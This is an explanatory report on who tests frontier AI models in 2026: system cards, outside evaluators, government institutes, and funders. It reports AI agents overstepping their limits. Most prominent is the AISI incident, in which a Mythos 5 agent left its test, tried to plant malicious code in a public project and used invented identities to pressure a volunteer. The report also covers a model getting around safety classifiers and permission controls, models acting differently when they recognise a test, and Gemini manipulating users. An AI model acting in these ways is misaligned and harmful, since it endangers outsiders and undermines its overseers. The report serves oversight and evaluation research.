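SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows more clearly how a company can use an outside finding. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI had given it a version without the classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous biology requests. That version refused only 2.1 percent of requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests, even without the classifiers.

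Before releasing the model on November 17, OpenAI fixed the weakness the outside team had found and supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all the public safeguards had blocked the requests throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly to someone who had bypassed the classifiers or had permission to use the model without them.

The table lists outside organizations named in four system cards from the second half of 2026: Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5, its September card for Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The GPT-6.2 entry comes from a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

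| Model | Outside organization | Risk examined | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI | Hacking | Tested the model on simulated networks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | Automated AI research | Assessed the model |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Frontier Design Group | Biology | Worked with Anthropic on the crop-disease exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Known biological weapons | Helped develop virology tasks |
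| Claude Mythos 5.1 | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety | Known biological weapons | Supplied the virology test with images |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Dyno Therapeutics | New biological weapons | Partnered on tests of biological design |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Misaligned behavior; whether monitors can detect it | Evaluated the model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Misaligned behavior | Evaluated the model |
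| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | Hidden instructions in web pages or files that hijack an agent | Worked with OpenAI on attacks |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Sequitur Research | Biology | Tested how much simulated laboratory work the model could do alone |

A system card may name an outside organization that did not examine the unreleased model. For example, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop tasks that Anthropic had already used on earlier models. They contributed expertise, which is different from independently checking the result.

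### What reaches the system card

A system card reports only part of a company's testing, and some of the tests it reports did not directly affect the release decision. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI separates the evaluations it used to judge whether the model had reached a given danger level from those it includes for information. It describes one biology test as exploratory. The model had to predict whether experiments would support certain hypotheses, and the test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

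Companies also revise their cards after release. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month. It corrected health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and added a warning that the lack of observed failures did not prove the model was reliable everywhere. These changes are useful, but anyone who read the card only on the day of release would have missed them.

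The company may also review and edit outside evaluators' findings. METR disclosed that it drafted its summaries for Anthropic's cards, that Anthropic had a chance to review and edit them, and that METR approved the final text.

Critics have also questioned what the published numbers mean. Anthropic measures how often its models recognize that they are being tested, since a model that knows this might behave better than usual. For Mythos 5.2, it reported that this recognition appeared to influence something the model did in 43 percent of the transcripts from one automated audit, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with trying to measure the problem and admitting that it lowers confidence in the results, but argues that the system card gives readers almost no idea how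 much the recognition changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because the influence in those transcripts could have been limited to trivial choices or could have made a dangerous model look safe.

### Why company evaluators may ignore published benchmarks

Röttger and colleagues found that companies seldom reported results on open safety datasets. Interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) may partly explain why. The researchers interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of them working in industry at the time and one at a university. Those in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations to make real decisions, but used red teaming, user logs and user feedback for this instead of published benchmarks.

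OpenAI's use of difficult cases from its own products fits this account. Unlike a fixed public benchmark, such tests can change as users change, and they show problems that people have encountered. One interviewee thought contamination was so widespread that a test question is valid only until someone shares it. Two others, discussing quality more broadly, said that even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm in one mental-health benchmark, and that ideas about offensive stereotypes varied between parts of the world.

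The interviewees also doubted that good scores meant much. One thought companies often published safety benchmarks for publicity, and another worried that these benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety.

Developers often did not know whether anyone used their work. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether other companies had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, could collect feedback from companies and pass it on to developers.

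Five interviews can show that some company evaluators avoid published benchmarks, but not how many do. If only half of all company evaluators avoided them, four picked at random would still all do so one time in sixteen. The sample also wasn't random, because Li and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and social media. The interviewees had worked on topics such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so their experience may not apply to teams that test for weapons or hacking.

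The September card for Mythos 5.1 also includes results on BBQ, the public test of social bias, so companies evidently still report some published benchmarks. Li and colleagues' interviews suggest that these results may have little influence on what the companies do.

### Where red teams sit and what limits them

System cards describe tests and results but reveal little about office politics. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eight worked inside technology companies, two worked for firms that sell red teaming, and most of the rest worked in universities or on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. Many tested particular products, such as a virtual fitting room or a therapy app, rather than new frontier models.

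Eleven participants said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes began just before release. A serious flaw found that late can force a redesign and delay the launch, so managers have a reason to hope testers find only small flaws. Red teams usually face a "blue team" of defenders, often the same engineers who built the system. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the blue team should win.

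Another participant had tested weather-forecasting software. His team made the system produce fake disaster reports, which managers at first thought might attract attention on social media. The team then got into the system behind the forecasts and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, and the managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

Both of these testers worked for outside firms. Their stories suggest that anyone whose boss wants to please the developer can come under pressure, including a supposedly external red team. They are poor evidence that employees are less independent than contractors. Employees also described tension. A woman who tested the virtual fitting room said her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

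Regulation could narrow testing instead of strengthening it. One employee of a social media company checked whether an AI system posted comments containing keywords from a banned list, and his team's discussions did not go beyond that list. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would probably go after the worst. Other participants thought that red teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws in predictable places. Few teams used research involving the people they were supposed to protect.

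Most of the in-house participants gave the size of their red team. The answers ranged from eight to 50 people, though the man who reported 50 also said his own team had four members. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams are consistently small and have less power than the defenders. Each number describes one workplace at one time, so the numbers cannot show whether AI companies expanded or cut their safety teams during 2025 and 2026. They are also weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, which have far more money and face different laws.

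The findings are a reason to check, at any company, whether testers can still stop or change a product when they find a problem. OpenAI's alignment tests before internal use are promising in this respect because a bad result can block a model before the company has promised it to customers, though the company still decides what counts as a pass.

### Should companies test their own models?

The strongest reason for AI companies to test their own models is access. Anthropic's staff can review training data, study a model's internal workings and monitor what it does in everyday use. Through this monitoring, they found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers and broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. If something happens once in 10,000 tasks, an outsider who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. Insiders can also test a model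 before employees start using it, when outsiders may not know it exists.

Employees can also work faster, because they can test a new snapshot as soon as it is ready, fix a problem and test again. Outsiders must wait for access, and the company may have replaced the version they are testing by the time they finish. Some results also need to stay private, because a detailed account of how a model helped somebody design a pathogen could be as dangerous as the model.

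The conflict of interest is just as clear. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money if it delays the release, and the people who judge the test results work for that company. This can matter even if they hide nothing, because many results are ambiguous. In one test for Mythos 5.1, a helpful-only version ran simulated campaigns to influence people. It scored in a range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but Anthropic made that judgment about a test and a threshold it had chosen itself.

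Companies do publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," and OpenAI admitted that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. These disclosures are evidence that self-testing is more than public relations, but weaker evidence that the companies disclose everything important, since readers cannot see what the companies leave out.

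Of the three arguments for inside testing, secrecy is the weakest reason to exclude outsiders. SecureBio's virologists asked high-risk questions of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards. If a company can trust outside specialists with that access, the hazard justifies limiting what they publish, but not restricting testing to employees.

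## Government institutes and access to unreleased models

SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI allowed it, and most government testers also depend on company permission. Neither the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London nor the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States has a legal right to examine an unreleased model. Company permission stopped being enough for AISI in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

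### What the institutes test

Britain opened AISI in November 2023, and by May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers. According to the latest annual report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), AISI had more than 100 technical staff. By then it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

In 2024 UK AISI said it mostly chose to test systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It said its first tests covered hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society.

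The work AISI has published since then leans toward hacking. Between January and late October 2026, eight posts on its blog dealt mainly with how well models can hack, two were about chemical and biological risks, and two were about how AI influences people. The blog shows which dangers the public hears most about from AISI, but it is a poor guide to how staff divide their time, since results on biological weapons are often too dangerous to publish.

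Many of the hacking tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that an AI agent tries to break into over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. METR had found the same problem with GPT-5.4. The tests of influence are closer to everyday use. One checks whether AI systems say they are AI when people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

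CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* (Keller, Steed and Bergman) presents CAISI's work as part of NIST's effort to measure the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found weaker at hacking than the leading American models.

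The table compares these two institutes with five other bodies. The sums come from government announcements made when an institute or its predecessor opened, so they cover different periods and don't show current spending.

| Body | Main role | Staff or money | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tests frontier models and their safeguards | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | None |
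| US CAISI | Tests models and develops ways to measure them | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose AI | More than 125 staff (2025) | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research and advice on evaluation | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Testing and advice to government | A$29.9 million (2025) | None |
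| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Research and testing methods | S$50 million for the research center that hosts it (2022) | None |
| INESIA, France | Coordinates existing state bodies | Draws on those bodies' staff | None |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has called AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI probably has more people testing models than the EU AI Office, whose staff have to administer a body of law.

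### The international network

A network of such institutes has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members started it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego a year later, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

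The new name suits the members' joint work, which is mostly working out how to test. When they met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just finished their first guide to good practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that individual members also wrote about problems they had run into. France's institute advised testers who are short of time to start by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then to run light tests and follow up with more thorough ones only if the first tests find something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole product, including its tools and settings, rather than the model alone.

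The network's joint tests have served the same purpose. In an exercise published in July 2025, members tried out ways of testing AI agents and examined how well AI models could judge what the agents had done. They were mainly looking for flaws in the methods, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking models. Singapore, a small country with four official languages, led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Britain led the part on hacking, the risk that dominates its institute's blog. One exercise can't establish a pattern, but this division of work suggests that a network led entirely from London or Washington might have tested different things.

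China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it builds some of the world's strongest models and has state testing bodies. Neither is India, which hosted an international AI summit in February 2026. The network has no members from Latin America or the Middle East, and Kenya is the only one from Africa.

Britain and the United States made a separate agreement in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI still had an agreement with CAISI, as well as one with Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Six months later the White House intervened to delay British access despite the agreement with CAISI.

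### Who can demand a model

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the goodwill of AI companies, and that only new legislation could change that. British ministers have presented this goodwill as earned. In one debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government's spokesperson said AISI had early access because developers respected it. That may well be why developers grant access, but the explanation leaves out the role of their own government.

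In the United States, companies also submit models to CAISI voluntarily. Cybersecurity Dive describes this as a reversal by the Trump administration, which had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. The White House began to reconsider after Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws.

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that something close to licensing has emerged. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could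 not restore them until July 1.

In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. Even if that is technically true, a company that has already lost access to its foreign customers once has good reason to agree when the government asks to test a model. CAISI has no more legal power than AISI, but it is part of the department that imposed the controls.

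Only the EU has a law that lets it demand access. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to provide access for an evaluation, through an online connection or by handing over source code. The evaluation must be to check whether the company is complying with the law or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and the Commission exercises them through the AI Office.

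The European power is stronger than any power AISI has, but it applies only to companies that put models on the European market and is not a general right to test models before release. A company that first offers a model only in the United States could probably keep it from European testers during that time, when the model's dangers are least understood.

### How early access works

A government institute needs an agreement with a company before it can test the company's unreleased models. According to DSIT, AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers. AISI also signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards. These agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline to submit a particular model without breaking the law.

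The company then connects the tester to the model, usually by keeping the model on its own computers and letting the tester send requests over the internet. The tools the model uses, and any network it is supposed to attack, can run on the tester's machines. AISI runs its agents inside virtual machines, simulated computers that separate the agents from the rest of its systems.

AISI can also use some models with the company's classifiers for hacking requests switched off, much as SecureBio did with the classifiers for biology. This matters as much as getting access before release, and testers still need the company's cooperation for it once the model is on sale.

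Testers get little time with unreleased models. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and 22 days passed between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release. The American framework's 30-day limit is longer than either. A hurried test can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found that when it raised the usual caps on computing power, agents could solve harder tasks and the pace of AI progress looked different. A tester with two weeks and little computing power may therefore report that a model failed a task it could have completed with a longer run.

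Secrecy limits what the public learns from government tests. UK AISI argues that state testers are especially suited to judging national security risks, partly because they can use relevant information in their tests. Some of that information is presumably secret, which makes the tests harder to publish or repeat. AISI has published results for named models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. But it had tested more than 30 models by the time of DSIT's report, and the headlines and summaries on its blog name only about a dozen. Others may appear in the full papers or in pooled results. Readers who want AISI's findings on a particular model may have to rely on a few lines in the company's system card.

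### The July 2026 testing incident

Switching off safeguards is risky for the tester too. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had been trying to solve a hacking exercise by acting against real people and organizations on the internet. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

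AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models never did so in their 44 runs. If the runs were independent, a tester who had time for only five runs with Mythos 5 would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing no such behavior. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

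AISI had made the behavior easier by deliberately giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and by not telling them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by the intended route, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable, and that it had no live monitoring designed for the test.

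The incident is therefore better evidence of what such models can do under loose controls than of how often they would do it in ordinary use. It is still unusually good evidence, because AISI counted the runs in which nothing went wrong and published its own mistakes. AISI also asked METR for an outside review. In October it published a further investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

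AISI ended all runs of the exercise within an hour of the alert. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models and paused its highest-risk cyber tests, which it restarted in October. On October 1 it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

AI companies kept releasing models after the alert. By the end of September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical," so a government might want a second opinion on a model like that.

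AISI examined Astra during the pause, but OpenAI's system card credits AISI with testing for misaligned behavior and whether monitors could detect that behavior, not with testing hacking. In July, before the incident, AISI had tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated networks. The pause may explain why the tests differed, although OpenAI could have had its own reasons for wanting other tests.

The incident also led AISI to test for a new behavior, unauthorized attacks on software projects. On September 28, about three and a half weeks after Astra's release, it reported that the model carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. So AISI kept testing, but did less of the work that required the most dangerous setup. No published evidence shows that another tester took over that work.

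### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September to a set of American organizations only, and did not submit it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Britain's Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week.

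On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The official said Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model."

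A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's model. Neither company would discuss the request with reporters, and the White House did not reply to their questions.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. According to the summary of that report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters repeated the news but got no immediate response from the administration, OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence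 for the request, which a British official had confirmed.

It is harder to establish which models AISI missed.

| Model | Released in September 2026 | Evidence about AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Start of the month | AISI's director acknowledged that it had none |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | AISI tested it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Press reports link it to the request |
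| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Press reports link them to the request |

Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the three models of September 22 as the ones the White House wanted to review first. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly, so outsiders can't be sure that AISI had to wait for all three.

Astra is hard to reconcile with a policy covering "every new frontier model." American testers may have already finished with it, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. The timing of Mythos 5.1 is also odd. If the White House's order led Anthropic to restrict the model, as Butcher says, then Anthropic would have known of the order about three weeks before the press did.

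Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption may have been longer. If AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 until the reversal, it waited about 40 days after the model's release and also lost whatever testing time it would normally have had before the release.

Even a 17-day interruption could take up all the time available for a round of testing before a release. METR had ten business days, or two weeks, with Mythos 5.1. Seventeen days is also about a seventh of a model generation, based on a statement by Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who told fellow peers that 12 months equals three generations of frontier models, as Computer Weekly reported.

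The White House had a plausible reason for going first. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government systems, every additional organization that has it is another place it could leak or escape from. AISI had also lost control of agents in July, although no official publicly gave that as a reason. Still, the risk could have justified requiring AISI to improve its security, or giving the US a short head start with a fixed end date. The request had no reported deadline.

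### Whether AISI should rely less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted and should develop work that doesn't need it. They recommend that it help British testing firms grow by supporting Inspect, its free testing software, and by helping to set the standards that firms must meet to test AI for critical infrastructure. They also call for more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify an AI agent and trace its actions.

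AISI already does a lot of work that requires nobody's permission. For example, it tests open-weight models and tracks how far they trail the best closed ones. The White House can't stop this work, because anyone can download and run open-weight models. In 2026, AISI found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government planning its cyber defenses can use that figure to estimate how soon criminals will have today's best hacking abilities without any company's safeguards.

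AISI might also be freer to criticize companies if it depended less on them for access. A tester that needs permission to test a company's next model may soften its criticism of the current one. AISI's unflattering finding about Astra is some evidence that AISI has not done this, though outsiders can't see what it leaves out of its reports.

If a model is tested only after release, the problems testers find can't be fixed before customers use it. Before any customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI fixed the weakness that SecureBio had found in it. Companies also use new models internally before release, and a tester who waits for the public version can learn little about that period.

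Giving up early access would save AISI from some delays, but its most revealing tests would still depend on the companies. With Mythos 5.1, for example, AISI could have studied the public version, Fable 5.1, as soon as it was on sale, but it still needed Anthropic's help to learn what the model would do without Fable's stronger safeguards.

Some British politicians would prefer to make cooperation compulsory. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked in an early September letter to Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Westminster Brief records that Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, has asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. She observed that AISI's pre-release testing did not stop Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualized images.

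Her example is a good reason not to treat AISI as a general safety check, but a right to test would not have solved the problem. AISI can't block a release, so even if a tester with full access to Grok had found the fault, the company could still have launched it. Preventing such images requires both a tester who looks for that harm and a regulator who can act on the result.

A British law would also have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model in Britain. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling the model there later, but by then American organizations would have been using it for weeks. Diplomacy seems to have restored access in October, so an agreement between the two governments that set a maximum delay would address the autumn's problem more directly than new duties for companies.

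AISI has good reason to keep seeking early access to models, especially versions without safeguards, while keeping enough other work going to occupy its staff if a developer refuses. Work on open-weight models suits this purpose because it uses the same skills. Helping British testing firms win contracts is less suitable because it would draw on the same hundred or so technical staff and give AISI an interest in the success of firms whose methods it should be free to criticize.

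## Independent testers and the money behind them

AISI asked METR for an outside review of its July incident, and METR's published list of donors includes AISI. That doesn't mean the review was lenient. Independent testers often have some connection to the bodies they examine, because few organizations have the skills to judge such an incident and few donors pay for the work.

### METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI

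METR is in Berkeley, California. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. METR became known for measuring what AI agents can do. It now also studies whether agents might act in ways nobody intended, and whether people could catch and stop them. For one such study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models and read the models' intermediate reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

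This access comes with strict secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and that only researchers working on an evaluation may see the model's answers. Those researchers also use a secret copy of METR's software. These precautions protect the companies but also prevent most METR staff from reading the raw answers and challenging a colleague's interpretation.

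METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced the grant, which METR shared with the research institute RAND. METR's share was about $17 million. Later donors include foundations, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

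Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, specializes in testing AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *About Apollo* reports that the organization ran evaluations for all major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026, Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its work was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it.

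The change brought in investors, led by the venture firm 50Y. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. It gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI. Apollo's announcement mentions no veto, so the other two directors can presumably outvote him.

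Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says evaluations are now the research team's "second priority," because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. The first priority is to find out whether and how training produces scheming. Apollo has also built Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents and blocks dangerous actions. Selling this tool means Apollo benefits when customers worry about agents, but it also benefits from staying on good terms with the AI companies whose repeat business it wants. There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out.

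FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, also works in Berkeley and studies how AI systems fail under attack or deceive people. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes the group's plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. One of FAR.AI's tests found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when someone asked for the same thing directly. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

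Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, has granted FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation tests for a consortium serving the EU AI Office. It gave another $200,000 to Apart Research, a nonprofit running a six-month task force on the same subject. Private donors are paying for tests that a regulator needs to enforce its law. That may be the quickest way to get the tests, but the regulator would need to find another way if the donors lost interest.

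### Commercial firms and their buyers

Commercial red-teaming firms have much more funding than most nonprofits. Alice, an Israeli firm formerly called ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet before applying that knowledge to AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Schwartz* that it raised $140 million in August 2026, bringing its total funding to $280 million. Alice tests models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which models, citing confidentiality.

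Readers therefore can't connect Alice's work to a particular release. They can learn more about SecureBio's test of one OpenAI model than about any of Alice's work for AI companies.

Several testing firms have recently been sold to larger companies. Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, announced its purchase of one, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) covers the sale of another.

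| Firm | Buyer | Announced | Buyer's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterbox Labs | Red Hat | December 2025 | Add safety testing to its AI products |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Build testing into its platform for AI agents |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 2026 | Add security and compliance tools to its platform |
| Haize Labs | Beacon Software | September 2026 | Create a research group for the companies it owns |
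| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | Test models and agents before customers deploy them |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | Monitor agents and record what they do |

OpenAI is the only buyer in the table that builds frontier models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes Promptfoo as a startup that helps large businesses find security problems in AI during development. It had just over 20 employees, but more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used its tools, according to OpenAI's announcement, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap*. Businesses can use such tools to compare OpenAI's models with those of its rivals, and OpenAI now owns the tools. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI promised to keep improving the open-source version. Outsiders can inspect that code for signs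 of favoritism.

The sale of Haize Labs further reduced frontier testing by removing an outside tester that had done red teaming for leading AI companies since 2024. Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*, reports that its team will now serve Beacon's 45 software companies, whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies." Those customers may benefit from the change.

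CrowdStrike, a security company, did not disclose what it was paying for Dreadnode and Fiddler. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attacks against a model or agent and ranks the weaknesses it finds. These tests are useful to a bank about to deploy an agent, but they reveal little about dangers nobody has described yet.

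More firms may be sold. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks about OpenAI buying Trail of Bits, a firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Most nonprofit testers depend on a small group of philanthropic funders. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, estimates how much each one gives. Manifund, which runs a website where people can fund AI safety projects, includes itself among the funders.

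| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
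| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | About $17 million | About $53 million |

Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It supplied about 72 percent of the listed funding in 2025 and should supply about 54 percent in 2026. The HHI, a measure of concentration, would fall from about 0.54 to 0.33 for the listed funders. Even 0.33 is far above the 0.042 that Cebrian and colleagues reported for influence over benchmarks, so funding seems much more concentrated than authorship.

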